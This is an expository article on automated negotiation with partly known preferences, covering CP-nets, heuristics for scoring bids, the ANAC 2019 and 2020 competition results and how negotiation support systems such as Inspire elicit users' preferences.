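Each statement in a CP-net holds "other things being equal". An owner who prefers a rent of €400 to €500 prefers the cheaper of two bids that differ only in rent, but may still prefer a €500 bid to a €400 bid that differs in other ways. The idea dates from 1999, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) sets out the full theory.

To build the network, the agent asks the user which other issues affect their preference on each issue. These are the issue's parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the issue. The user then ranks the issue's values for every combination of its parents' values, and these rankings form the issue's preference table.

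Take a van lease with two rents (€400 or €500), two lengths (6 or 24 months) and a choice of insurance or none. The graph has a single arrow, from insurance to length, and the tables contain four statements:

- Insurance is better than no insurance.
- With insurance, 24 months is better than six.
- Without insurance, six months is better than 24.
- A rent of €400 is better than one of €500.

An improving flip changes one issue to a value that its table ranks higher, given the rest of the bid. One bid is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads up to it from the other. For example, the agent can start from 24 months without insurance, shorten the contract to six months, add insurance and then lengthen the contract again. At a fixed rent, this puts all four combinations in order:

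24 months, insured ≻ 6 months, insured ≻ 6 months, uninsured ≻ 24 months, uninsured

The order looks like two ladders side by side, one for each rent. Each €400 bid is one flip above the €500 bid with the same length and insurance. The best bid is €400 for 24 months with insurance, and the worst is €500 for 24 months without it.

Bids of €400 a month for six months and €500 a month for 24 months, both with insurance, are incomparable. No chain of flips connects them in either direction, because the owner hasn't said whether the longer contract is worth another €100 a month. Five of the other 27 pairs are also incomparable. If the owner's preference on length didn't depend on insurance, nine of the 28 pairs would be incomparable.

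The statements also imply that, at the same rent, any bid with insurance beats any bid without it, even if the insured contract has the wrong length. The owner may not have intended this, and Boutilier and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that a parent's preference takes priority over its child's in this way.

Ties can even make the statements contradictory. Suppose the owner doesn't mind about insurance, other things being equal, but keeps the two statements about length. Then 24 months with insurance is better than six months with it, which is as good as six months without it. Six months without insurance is better than 24 months without it, which is as good as 24 months with it, so 24 months with insurance is better than itself. A network without ties is consistent as long as its arrows don't form a loop.

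### Conceding without knowing what it costs

In a simple bidding strategy, the agent starts with the user's best bid, moves down to the next best and so on, and accepts any counter-offer at least as good as its own last bid. The van agent can choose its first bid but not its second, because it can't rank shortening the contract against raising the rent. If it offers €400 for six months and the company replies with €500 for 24 months, both with insurance, the agent can't tell whether to accept. It also can't tell how much the owner loses with each concession. Giving up 18 months and giving up insurance are each a single flip, but one may matter far more to the owner than the other.

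An agent would be wrong to treat incomparable bids as equally good. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of Bob, who can't yet choose between a piano class for three and more expensive one-to-one lessons with another teacher. If he were indifferent, he could toss a coin, but he wants to attend the trial lessons before deciding.

Bonatti and colleagues revise the axioms of decision theory to allow for such cases. One of their axioms implies that if two deals are incomparable, a person has no reason to strictly prefer one lottery between them to another. This is awkward for a negotiator because every offer is a kind of lottery. Without further information, the agent can't use the chances of acceptance to choose between two deals it couldn't otherwise compare.

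A CP-net also lacks a reservation value, because it ranks deals only against each other. The agent can find out which deals are acceptable by asking the owner a few questions, since each answer also applies to other bids. If the owner prefers €500 for six months with insurance to no deal, every bid ranked above it is acceptable too, so all four bids with insurance are acceptable. If the owner prefers no deal to €400 for six months without insurance, every bid ranked below that one is also unacceptable. These two answers settle all eight bids without the owner having to score any of them.

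### Scores from the graph

Two 2010 papers, *Effective Negotiation with Partial Preference Information* (Aydoğan and Yolum) and one by Aydoğan, Taşdemir and Yolum, present strategies that search the graph of improving flips for bids to offer. In their later work, the agent instead estimates a utility for every bid, so that it can use ordinary strategies written for utility functions. *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014) describes six ways to make these estimates.

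The simplest way to score bids from a CP-net is by depth. A bid's depth is the length of the longest chain of improving flips from the worst bid to that bid. Dividing by the greatest depth in the graph gives a score from 0 to 1. These scores never contradict the CP-net, because if bid b is better than bid a, the longest chain to a can be extended to b, so b must be deeper.

A second method, the preferred-outcomes heuristic, instead uses the bids that are better than the one being scored. It adds up their depths, divides by the same total for the worst bid, and subtracts the result from 1.

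Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues had earlier proposed a method based on the Borda count, a voting rule, in *Heuristic-Based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation* (2013). The method lists every complete order that agrees with the CP-net and treats each as a vote. In each order, a bid gets one point for every bid below it. The van lease has 14 such orders. The table shows each bid's average points divided by seven, the most points a bid can get. The published method uses a slightly different scale but ranks these eight bids the same way.

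| Bid | Depth | Borda | Preferred outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400, 24 months, insured | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| €400, 6 months, insured | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| €500, 24 months, insured | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| €400, 6 months, uninsured | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| €500, 6 months, insured | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| €400, 24 months, uninsured | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| €500, 6 months, uninsured | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
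| €500, 24 months, uninsured | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The methods differ only on pairs of bids that the owner's statements don't rank. Depth gives the second and third bids the same score, while Borda puts the €400 bid ahead because it ranks higher in nine of the 14 orders. Depth also ranks €500 for six months with insurance above €400 for 24 months without it, while the preferred-outcomes heuristic ranks them the other way round. If the company would accept either as a last offer, the choice of heuristic would determine whether the van had insurance.

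Two methods can also rank the bids in the same order and still lead to different deals. The depth-level heuristic scores a bid by the share of all bids that are at its depth or lower. It orders the bids exactly as depth does, but gives the fourth and fifth bids 0.63 instead of 0.50. An agent with a reservation value of 0.6 would therefore accept those two bids only under the depth-level heuristic.

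### How much utility the heuristics lose

Aydoğan and colleagues wanted to find out what an agent loses by not knowing the numbers, so they asked ten students and academics about their holiday preferences. The holidays varied on six issues, including season, destination and transport, which gave 216 possible bids. Each person described their preferences both as a CP-net and as a UCP-net, which attaches a number to every value in the preference tables. The sum of a bid's numbers served as its true utility.

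Each person's agent negotiated ten times with each of ten opponents, whose additive utilities were randomly generated. The agent started with its highest-scoring bid and conceded by moving to lower-scoring ones. The opponents made random offers above a threshold and accepted the current offer if the negotiation reached 500 rounds.

| Source of the agent's scores | Average utility | At least as good as with true utilities | Average rounds |
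|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0.97 | n/a | 43 |
| Depth | 0.96 | 57.8% | 24 |
| Preferred outcomes | 0.95 | 57.2% | 33 |
| Random, but consistent with the CP-net | 0.95 | 57.5% | 40 |
| Random | 0.82 | 2.9% | not reported |

Depth lost only 0.01 on average and reached agreement faster. The speed may come from its many ties, since an agent that considers more bids equal to its own last offer will accept more counter-offers. Random scores that respected the CP-net (fourth row) did almost as well as depth, so nearly all the benefit in this test came from the order that people had stated rather than from how the agent filled the gaps.

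The loss was larger than average for one of the ten people. With Depth, this person's deals were worth 0.85 on average, against 0.91 with the true utilities, and the worst deal was worth 0.74 instead of 0.84. This person's CP-net had only one dependency, and its graph was the shallowest of the ten. A second test used a party-planning domain with 768 bids and three invented users. Depth lost about 0.02 for one user and 0.01 for another, and did very slightly better than the true utilities for the third.

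The 2013 experiment compared depth with Borda in a flat-rental negotiation with 18 possible bids. It used three CP-nets, each with four numerical profiles consistent with it, and 50 opponents for each profile. The average loss was 0.02 to 0.04 with depth and at most 0.03 with Borda. On the network with two dependencies, agents using Borda did marginally better than agents using the true utilities. This was possible because the agents conceded by a fixed rule, so knowing the true utilities didn't guarantee the best deal. Aydoğan and colleagues recommend Borda for small domains and depth for large ones, because the number of complete orders Borda has to count grows very quickly with the number of bids. Their program had to split the graph into groups of at most ten bids and count the orders within each.

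These losses are small, but the tests were easy. Every negotiation in the holiday study ended in agreement, so a badly estimated reservation value could do no harm. The agent's strategy used only the order of the scores, which is why depth and depth-level had identical results. The study therefore can't show what happens when an agent relies on the sizes of the gaps between scores, for example to weigh a safe deal against a risky one. The utilities treated as true may also be inaccurate. Aydoğan and colleagues observed that people found it hard to supply the numbers for a UCP-net and were more comfortable with CP-nets. Their software also made people revise any numbers that conflicted with the rules of the network, so mistakes in a CP-net could not show up as lost utility.

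### Bargaining on the order itself

An agent can also negotiate without scores under suitable rules. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, study two parties who take turns making offers, and no offer can be made twice. If they reject every earlier offer, the last remaining one becomes the deal. Each party has a complete ranking of the possible deals, and both prefer any deal to none.

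With eight bids, the party that moves second can refuse four offers. Suppose it refuses only its four worst bids and offers only its four best. Either one of the parties accepts one of those four best bids, or the four worst are all refused and the last bid left is one of the four best. The second party is therefore sure of a deal in the top half of its ranking, even if it knows nothing about the other side. The party that moves first can refuse only three offers, so it is sure only of a deal among its top five.

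Erlich and colleagues show that strategic play leads to a sensible compromise when both parties know each other's rankings. The result is always a bid that both parties would have reached if they had read down their rankings in step and stopped as soon as they had any bid in common.

The method needs no numbers because a worst-case guarantee depends only on the order of the bids. However, it needs a complete ranking, which a CP-net rarely provides. For the van lease, the four statements identify only two of the owner's top four bids, €400 with insurance for either length. The other two are among four possible bids.

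*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) uses CP-nets directly. Its protocol works through the issues one at a time in a random order, and the possible values of each issue form the branches of a tree. In each round, each agent privately marks the branch that could still lead to its best remaining deal. Once both have marked the same branch, that branch splits into the values of the next issue. An agent can return to an earlier branch if the current one becomes less attractive. The first phase ends when both have marked the same complete bid. In the second phase, each agent lists alternatives that it likes as much as the agreed bid or can't compare with it, and the other agent may choose one of them.

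Li and colleagues prove that the final deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. But their definition counts an incomparable deal as no worse, so the proof depends on the same assumption that the user won't mind the exchange. In the van lease, an agent that kept applying this rule could move from €400 for six months with insurance to €500 for 24 months with insurance, and then to €400 for six months without insurance. Each move is between incomparable bids, but the owner has lost the insurance and gained nothing in return. The protocol limits this danger by allowing only one round of replacements.

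The method needs very little computation. In simulations with 100 two-valued issues, each agent on average considered 155 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible bids and made 411 comparisons. The experiments measured computation, not how good the deals were, and Li and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

### Mediators and constraints

A mediator that knows both sides' preferences can look for good deals without an exchange of offers. Aydoğan and colleagues describe one such mediator, AutoMed, by Chalamish and Kraus. Each side sends it a CP-net with added weights for the importance of each issue. AutoMed ranks all the bids for each side and suggests Pareto-optimal ones when the talks need speeding up. The weights make all the bids comparable, but users have to supply numbers.

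Bonatti and colleagues suggest leaving unknown preferences unresolved and letting the user decide. They imagine someone who wants a smartphone and finds that ranking every offer would take as much effort as choosing one herself. Her agent could use a partial order to discard the inferior offers and return a short list. A mediator could do the same for the van lease. Suppose the company would agree to €500 for 24 months with insurance or to any of three uninsured bids: €400 for six months, €400 for 24 months and €500 for six months. The €400 six-month bid beats the other two uninsured bids, so the owner would only have to choose between it and the insured deal.

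This remains a proposal, since their paper offers axioms but no protocol or experiment. They also report an earlier finding about second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in these auctions can ordinarily do no better than bid their true value, but with partial preferences they can sometimes gain by overbidding. A mediator that relies on honest reports might therefore face the same problem.

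Constraints are another way to avoid a full utility function. In a model by Luo and colleagues, which Aydoğan and colleagues summarise, a buyer's agent reveals its constraints gradually, and the seller asks the agent to relax any that the seller can't meet. The constraints are fuzzy, so a deal can satisfy them to a degree, and they have priorities. They therefore express preferences like "cheap" or "fairly soon" well, but someone still has to supply numbers for the degrees and priorities.

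### The price of expressiveness

CP-nets are easy to write down when each issue has few parents. The van lease needs four statements for eight bids. But an issue with five parents, each with five values, needs a table with 3,125 rows.

An agent can easily find the best bid from a CP-net by going through the issues from parents to children and picking the top value for each. It can do the same when the opponent has already fixed some of the values, which is useful for making counter-offers. Deciding whether one bid is better than another is much harder, because the agent has to search for a chain of flips that can be very long. If all issues have two values and the arrows form a tree, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of issues. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks without loops, so no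 known method is fast in every case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) that the problem is PSPACE-complete when loops are allowed, and researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

An agent using depth scores avoids repeated searches by working out the whole graph once, before the talks. That is practical for 216 bids but not for millions. Boutilier and colleagues offer a way to order bids that takes less computation. The agent asks whether placing bid a above bid b would be consistent with the CP-net, rather than whether a is better than b. If the network has no loops, the agent can quickly find at least one consistent order for any two bids. These answers are enough to sort any list of bids without contradicting the user. A conceding agent needs only this sorted list, although the order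 of incomparable pairs in it is arbitrary.

### Do the scores smuggle in the missing numbers?

The obvious objection to scoring is that the owner chose a CP-net to avoid stating trade-offs, and the agent then invents them. Over six months, Borda ranks €400 a month without insurance above €500 a month with it. This implies that insurance isn't worth €100 a month to the owner, who never stated that trade-off.

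The invented trade-offs can also depend on irrelevant details. Depth ranks €500 for 24 months with insurance above €400 for 24 months without it, because the first bid is three flips above the worst one and the second is only one flip above it. If the company adds €425, €450 and €475 to the possible rents, the cheaper bid rises to four flips above the worst one, while the insured bid stays at three. Depth now ranks the cheaper bid higher, although neither the bids nor the owner's feelings about them have changed.

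The reply is that an agent has to choose something, and consistent scores at least prevent incoherent choices. An agent that follows the scores in the table would not make the two swaps that lose the insurance for nothing, because any scores that respect the CP-net rank the final bid below the first. The scores can be wrong only where the owner's stated preferences leave a gap, and in the holiday experiment those errors did little harm on average.

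This is a good defence of using scores to decide which bid to try next. It is much weaker when the agent uses them as quantities, as it must to apply a reservation value or decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. The experiments didn't test such uses, and the depth-level example shows that the decision can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. When two bids are incomparable, even their order is a guess. The agent could ask the owner which is better before accepting, for example, €500 for 24 months with insurance in place of €400 for six months with insurance. Unlike a list of scores, the graph shows exactly which pairs need that question.

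## What did the ANAC competitions of 2019 and 2020 show?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a method against opponents that its inventors had designed. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010, is a harder test because research teams enter programs that negotiate against each other. In 2019 and 2020, agents in its main league had to bargain for a user whose utility function they did not know.

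### 2019: a ranking in place of a utility function

In each negotiation, the agent received a ranking of d possible deals from worst to best, without numbers. The organisers generated the rankings at random from existing scenarios, for which they had a full additive utility function. If the agents reached a deal, the organisers scored each agent by its user's true utility function. An agent that had overvalued a bid therefore lost points and received no feedback on the error. The rules also prevented agents from carrying what they had learned into the next negotiation.

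The length of the ranking set the level of uncertainty, since a longer ranking left the agent less to guess. Baarslag (2019) explained in the call for entries, *CFP*, that the tournament would include scenarios with varying levels of uncertainty. Negotiations could last 1,000 rounds, with no discount for delay. Each agent also had a private reservation value between 0 and 1, which it had to compare with bids that were only ranked, as the buyer's agent did earlier.

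One of the two prizes went to the agent with the highest average utility for its own user, and the other to the agent whose deals had the highest average product of the two sides' utilities. The product favours balanced deals. A deal worth 0.9 to one side and 0.5 to the other has a product of 0.45, while a deal worth 0.7 to both has a product of 0.49.

*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for 21 agents, each of which met every other agent five times in each scenario. AgentGG won the prize for individual utility with an average of 0.757, ahead of KakeSoba (0.743) and SAGA (0.732). The weakest entry averaged 0.32. winkyAgent won the prize for the product with 0.563, ahead of FSEGA2019 (0.550) and AgentGP (0.546). According to ANAC's *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents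 Competition* (2019), AgentGG came from the University of Southampton and winkyAgent from Tianjin University. No agent finished in the top three for both prizes, as AgentGG was fifth by the product and winkyAgent was seventh by individual utility.

The successful agents estimated their users' utilities in different ways. AgentGG used statistical frequency modelling, which infers preferences from how often values occur. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate utility functions and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It graded the candidates by Spearman correlation, as Bagga and colleagues did in their firefly search. winkyAgent used batch gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the estimates slightly to reduce the total error.

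Aydoğan and colleagues concluded from the top agents' scores that an agent can reconstruct enough of the true utility function from a partial ranking. The scores are consistent with this but don't measure it. No competitor knew its user's true utility function, so there is no benchmark for how much the missing information lowered scores. An agent's score also depended on how well it modelled its opponent and how fast it conceded, so an agent with a poor user model could beat one with a good user model by bargaining better. The published averages also combine all levels of uncertainty, which hides how much worse the agents did with shorter rankings.

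The organisers next wanted to find out how much information an agent needs, so for 2020 they decided to give agents very sparse rankings and let them buy more information.

### 2020: comparisons for a price

As before, the agent started with a ranking, which now always included the best and worst possible bids. At any time during the negotiation, it could pick another bid and ask the simulated user which of a set of other bids were better and which were worse. In its call for entries, ANAC (2020) set a default penalty of 0.1 per request and a limit of 200 rounds. The agent's score was the true utility of the deal minus the total penalty. ANAC also announced a separate prize for the most innovative way of asking.

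If the talks failed, the agent received the utility of a reservation bid, which it knew. Unlike in 2019, it could therefore include "no deal" in its ranking.

The charge was per request, however many comparisons the request involved. As *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* points out, asking where a new bid belongs in a ranking of n bids yields n comparisons for a single charge. A person answering that request would need up to six comparisons to place one bid among 50 others, even if they halved the list at each step.

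Thirteen agents entered the tournament, and its settings were milder than the call had suggested. *AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) reports charges of 0.01 and 0.001 per request and a limit of 100 rounds. There were four domains, each with two user profiles.

| Domain | Issues | Possible bids | Bids ranked at the start | Utility of no deal | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
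| Flight Booking | 3 | 36 | 10 | about 0.6 | 6 |
| Japan Trip | 4 | 192 | 50 | about 0.2 | 10 |
| Fitness | 5 | 1,280 | 50 | about 0.2 | 15 |
| Party | 6 | 3,072 | 75 | about 0.6 | 16 |

The last column gives the number of weights and scores that remain free in an additive utility function once the agent knows the best and worst bids. This number follows from the size of each domain.

### AgentKT

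AgentKT, by Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, was one of the five finalists. Its designers presented its parts as simple baselines for later competitors to try to improve on.

The agent first finds out which issues matter most. It takes the best possible bid, changes one issue to its value in the worst bid, and asks where the result belongs in the ranking. It does this for each issue, so K issues take K questions. In the original van lease, with weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for insurance, the best bid is €400 for six months with insurance. Raising the rent to €500 lowers the utility to 0.5, lengthening the contract to 24 months lowers it to 0.7, and dropping the insurance lowers it to 0.8. The agent never sees these utilities, but the order of the three bids shows that rent matters most and insurance least.

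AgentKT then sets the weights from that order alone. If σ is an issue's position, counting from 1 for the least important to K for the most important, its weight is

w = 1/(2K) + (σ − 1)/(K(K − 1))

With five issues, the weights are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The most important issue always gets three times the weight of the least important one, whoever the user is. For the van lease, the formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which is close to the owner's true weights. It would give the same result for an owner whose true weights were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.

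Next, the agent estimates the score of each value by constrained optimisation. The values in the best bid score 1 and those in the worst bid score 0. The agent uses a standard routine called COBYLA to search for the remaining scores that violate the ranking as little as possible. This is much like the linear program described earlier, except that the weights are already fixed, so there may be no scores that fit the ranking exactly.

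Suppose a user with five issues gives price a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. This user prefers a bid with the best price and the worst of everything else (0.6) to a bid with the worst price and the best of everything else (0.4). AgentKT would value these bids at 0.3 and 0.7, which reverses the user's preference. No choice of scores can correct this, because both bids contain only values whose scores are fixed at 0 or 1. In preliminary tests, AgentKT's designers found that estimating the weights and scores together was more accurate.

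The agent then asks three more questions, one about each of the first three unranked bids that its bidding strategy selects. It expects these bids to be good for the user, and it estimates the scores again after each answer. The designers had no time to test whether three was the right number. In total, AgentKT plans K + 3 questions, six in Flight Booking and nine in Party, regardless of the charge or how many bids are already ranked.

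AgentKT offers only the best possible bid while it is asking. Until halfway through the negotiation, it accepts nothing and makes random offers above a minimum estimated utility, which falls from 0.95 to 0.825. It then looks for bids good for both sides, giving its own user's utility 1.5 to 1.8 times as much weight as the opponent's. It estimates the opponent's preferences from how often each value appears in the opponent's offers. In the last round, it accepts any bid it estimates to be better than no deal.

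### AhBuNe Agent

The winner, AhBuNe Agent, uses the user's ranking of bids more directly and does not estimate a full utility function. Before asking the user for more preference information, it checks whether it needs the information and whether the penalty for asking is acceptable.

AhBuNe gives up at most 0.05 of utility to ask questions. That allows five questions at a charge of 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, but none at the default charge of 0.1. Before the negotiation starts, it asks about random bids only if its ranking is too short. The ranking must contain at least ten bids in domains with more than 100 possible bids, and at least 10% of the possible bids in smaller domains. The rankings in all four domains were long enough, so under this rule AhBuNe asked nothing at the start.

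To find out which issues matter, the agent numbers the ranked bids upwards from 0, the worst. For each value of an issue, it calculates the average position of the bids containing that value. If these averages differ widely, the issue is probably important. Yildirim and colleagues give an example with 20 ranked party plans. The average position is 10.2 for plans with a DJ, 8.7 for those with a band and 9.75 for those with MP3s, so music seems to matter little. For location, the average is 2.3 for plans in a ballroom and 13 for those in a party room. The standard deviation of the averages is 0.8 for music and 5.6 for location, so the agent considers location the most important issue.

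This method works well only if the values of the other issues are spread evenly over the ranking, as its designers acknowledge. In their example, all three ballroom plans also have handmade invitations and special cleaning equipment. The agent can't tell from the averages whether the user dislikes the ballroom, the invitations or the equipment.

AhBuNe makes an offer by taking the best bid it knows and changing the values of some issues. It avoids values from the lowest-ranked bids, unless they also appear near the top of the ranking, and prefers values from the opponent's first offer, which it assumes to be the opponent's favourite. The new bid must stay above a target utility, which rises from about 0.84 to 0.9, dips, rises again and then drops to about 0.7. AhBuNe's designers hoped that opponents would mistake some of these movements for concessions.

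In the tournament, AhBuNe asked its questions in the last 2% of the negotiation, or about two rounds out of 100. By then the opponent has made many offers. The agent picks those that differ most from the first, asks the user to place them in the ranking, and proposes the best acceptable one. The opponent will probably accept a bid it has already proposed, so the user's answers directly affect the final deal. AhBuNe chooses these questions by a rule of thumb, though calculating the value of information would often favour them too.

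### The finalists' results

| Rank | Agent | Average utility | Penalty for questions | Score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 | 52% | 0.861 |
| 2 | Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 | 70% | 0.751 |
| 3 | Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 | 68% | 0.743 |
| 4 | AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 | 54% | 0.865 |
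| 5 | ANGEL Party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 | 42% | 0.824 |

AgentKT obtained the highest average utility and would have won without the penalty for asking questions, which dropped it to fourth place. AhBuNe incurred less than a quarter of that penalty and obtained nearly the same utility. Hamming Agent and ANGEL Party asked no questions and finished second and last, respectively.

These agents also differed in ways other than asking. AhBuNe and AgentKT reached a deal in little more than half of their negotiations, but their deals were worth about 0.11 more on average than those of Hamming Agent and Shine Agent. The risk of holding out was limited, because ending without a deal was still worth about 0.6 in two of the four domains.

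The top four scores are also within 0.022 of each other. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, analysed the 2022 league and found that ranking agents by average score was not sufficiently robust. Caution seems wise here too, especially about the order of first and second place, which are 0.007 apart.

### Was asking unnecessary?

AgentKT's designers concluded from these results that an agent could do well without asking its user questions. Two of the five finalists had asked none, so the initial rankings probably contained enough information. The designers did not expect this to hold in general, and wrote that an agent should be able to recognise when it has enough information and stop asking. Yildirim and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They credited AhBuNe's victory to its effective use of questions and suggested that Hamming Agent and ANGEL Party may have fallen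 behind because they had less information about their users.

Settling the matter would require running the same agent with and without its questions, and neither paper reports such a test. The results allow only a rough calculation. AgentKT's average utility was 0.016 higher than Hamming Agent's. Even if its questions produced the whole difference, the penalty for asking them was about twice the gain. AhBuNe's average utility was 0.014 higher than Hamming Agent's, and its penalty was 0.007, so on the same generous assumption the gain was twice the penalty. AhBuNe's few late questions may therefore have been worthwhile, but AgentKT's fixed list of questions at the start probably was not.

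The size of the initial rankings supports the view of AgentKT's designers. In the Party domain, the 75 ranked bids were only 2.4% of the total, but the agent had to estimate only 16 numbers from them. About 50 ranked bids were enough for Tsimpoukis and colleagues' linear program, which had 31 unknown numbers. Japan Trip and Fitness each had 50 ranked bids, for 10 and 15 unknown numbers respectively. By that standard, three of the four domains gave the agents plenty of information.

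Flight Booking may have been different, since agents there had only ten ranked bids from which to estimate six unknown numbers. It was also the domain where AhBuNe had a large lead over Hamming Agent. AhBuNe's questions may have helped, but its tougher bargaining could explain the lead just as well, because ending without a deal was still worth about 0.6 in this domain.

The 2020 league therefore shows that an agent could do well without asking the user questions if it started with dozens of correctly ranked bids and knew that the user's utility was additive. This may not hold for an agent whose user has ranked only five bids. Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the charge per question. At the default of 0.1, the charges for AgentKT's six to nine questions would have totalled 0.6 to 0.9, more than the whole value of many deals.

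### What the simulated users left untested

The scoring did not penalize agents for using the initial ranking, but a real user would have had to produce it. Sorting 75 party plans takes at least 364 pairwise comparisons in the worst case. Participants in Zintgraf and colleagues' study of job offers made about 15 comparisons a minute, and at that pace the sorting would take 24 minutes before the negotiation starts. The scoring therefore left out most of the user's work. A league that also penalized agents for the initial ranking would have tested how an agent should divide its user's effort between ranking bids beforehand and answering questions later.

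The simulated users also never made a mistake. AgentKT is particularly vulnerable to errors because it derives its weights from the order of a few bids. In a negotiation over five issues, if the user misplaced one of those bids, the most important issue could get a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.30. AhBuNe's averages would reduce the effect of a single misplaced bid, but it builds its offers from the top-ranked bid and would do worse if that bid were wrong.

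Every user's utility function was additive, and the agents' designers knew it. AgentKT depends heavily on this, as the example of the bakery owner who wants a long contract only if it comes with insurance shows. That owner's best bid is €400 for 24 months with insurance, and the worst is €500 for 24 months without it. AgentKT would have to score 24 months as both 1 and 0, because it appears in both bids. The question about contract length would also be useless, because replacing 24 months with 24 months leaves the bid unchanged.

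The users were always available, even in the last two rounds, when AhBuNe asked its questions, whereas a person in a meeting might answer too late. Each question also carried the same penalty, however many the agent had already asked. The organisers recognised this limitation and planned to explore other ways of calculating the bother to the user.

### Later leagues

No later edition of the main league up to 2026 has returned to the problem of partly known preferences. According to Renting, the 2021 league went back to giving agents their users' linear utility functions and challenged them to learn from previous negotiations. The 2022 league kept that challenge, and in 2023 ANAC again asked for agents that could learn from every previous opponent. In 2024, ANAC gave agents both sides' utility functions and hid only the opponent's reservation value. In the 2025 league, agents had to coordinate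 a series of deals with different opponents, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

In 2026 the challenge was to mislead the opponent, and agents again had access to their own utility functions. According to the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the organisers compare each agent's estimate of its opponent's utility function with the true one, using the Kendall rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. Applying the same measure in 2019 and 2020 to each agent's estimate of its own user's utilities would have shown how good the user models were, independently of how well the agents bargained.

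ANAC may come closest to the problem of partly known preferences in 2027. ANAC (2026) has announced a Hybrid Intelligence league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team with a third party. The agent will work with a human partner instead of querying a stored utility function. The detailed rules have not been released, so it is unclear whether the human partners will bring their own preferences or receive them from the organisers.

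## How do negotiation support systems find out what a person wants?

Negotiation support systems are programs that advise a person who does the bargaining. Most of the evidence about how real people, rather than the simulated users in competitions, answer questions about their preferences comes from these systems. They can rate offers, suggest counter-offers and recommend when to accept, but only once they have a utility function for the user. Their users therefore have to express their preferences, just as people who leave the whole negotiation to an agent do.

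### Points for issues and values

Inspire was the first system designed to support two parties negotiating several issues over the web, and researchers have used it in many studies. Its user builds a scoring system, an additive utility function on a scale from 0 to 100. The user first divides 100 points among the issues. Within each issue, the best value gets all of the issue's points, the worst gets none, and the user decides how many to give the others.

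The bakery owner from the first example would give 50 points to rent, 30 to length and 20 to insurance. A rent of €400 would get all 50 points and €450 would get 30. If the rent can be any amount, the program draws straight lines between the values the owner has rated, so €425 scores 40.

Inspire's original method, a form of hybrid conjoint analysis, also lets the user check complete deals. The program shows several deals with their total scores, and the user can correct any total that looks wrong. For example, €400 for 24 months without insurance scores 50 points, the same as €500 for six months with insurance. An owner who dreads two uninsured years would notice that these deals should not score the same, although each separate rating had seemed reasonable. The program can then adjust the points, as far as the additive form allows.

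Inspire uses the scores to rate each offer and to draw a graph of the concessions so far. After an agreement, it can also use both sides' scores to look for a deal that both would prefer. A mistake in the points therefore affects all of these results. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support* points out that negotiators sometimes misuse even this simple rating method, and that a deal with a good score may then be weak or even unprofitable.

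### How accurate are the points?

Checking whether people have scored their own preferences correctly is hard because nobody else knows the right answer. In two sets of Inspire negotiations in 2015 and 2016, researchers avoided this problem by giving participants somebody else's preferences. Students in eight countries represented either a musician or a broadcasting company in talks about concerts, songs, royalties and a signing bonus, with 240 possible deals. Each student had to turn a written description and a chart of their client's priorities into points. The chart used circles in one set of negotiations and bars in the other. The results counted towards a course grade.

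The analysis covered the 335 students who represented the musician. Each student's scoring system contained one ranking of the issues and one ranking of the values within each issue, five rankings in total. Only about 22% of the students got all five rankings right, whichever chart they had, and about 7% got none right. On average, students got slightly under two thirds of the rankings right.

About three quarters of students correctly ranked the values for each of concerts, royalties and the bonus, where the musician's preferences ran steadily up or down the list. Fewer did so for songs, where 14 was the best number and 15 was worse. Students ranked the issues themselves correctly in only 34.5% of cases with circles and 28% with bars. The musician considered two of the issues equally important, so giving one a single point more than the other counted as an error. The form also listed the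 last two issues in a different order from the description, which many students apparently didn't notice. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) also found that Inspire users relied on rules of thumb when they built their scoring systems.

The researchers also measured how far the points were from the musician's preferences in size. With true weights wᵢ and scores eᵢ, and the student's versions wᵢ′ and eᵢ′, the error is

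Σᵢ |wᵢ − wᵢ′| + Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵥ |eᵢ(v) − eᵢ′(v)|

where the weights add up to 100 and the second sum runs over the values v of each issue. Suppose somebody representing the bakery gives rent 40 points instead of 50 and length 40 instead of 30, and then gives €450 half of the points for rent instead of 60%. The wrong weights add 20 to the error and the wrong score adds 50 × 0.1 = 5, for a total of 25.

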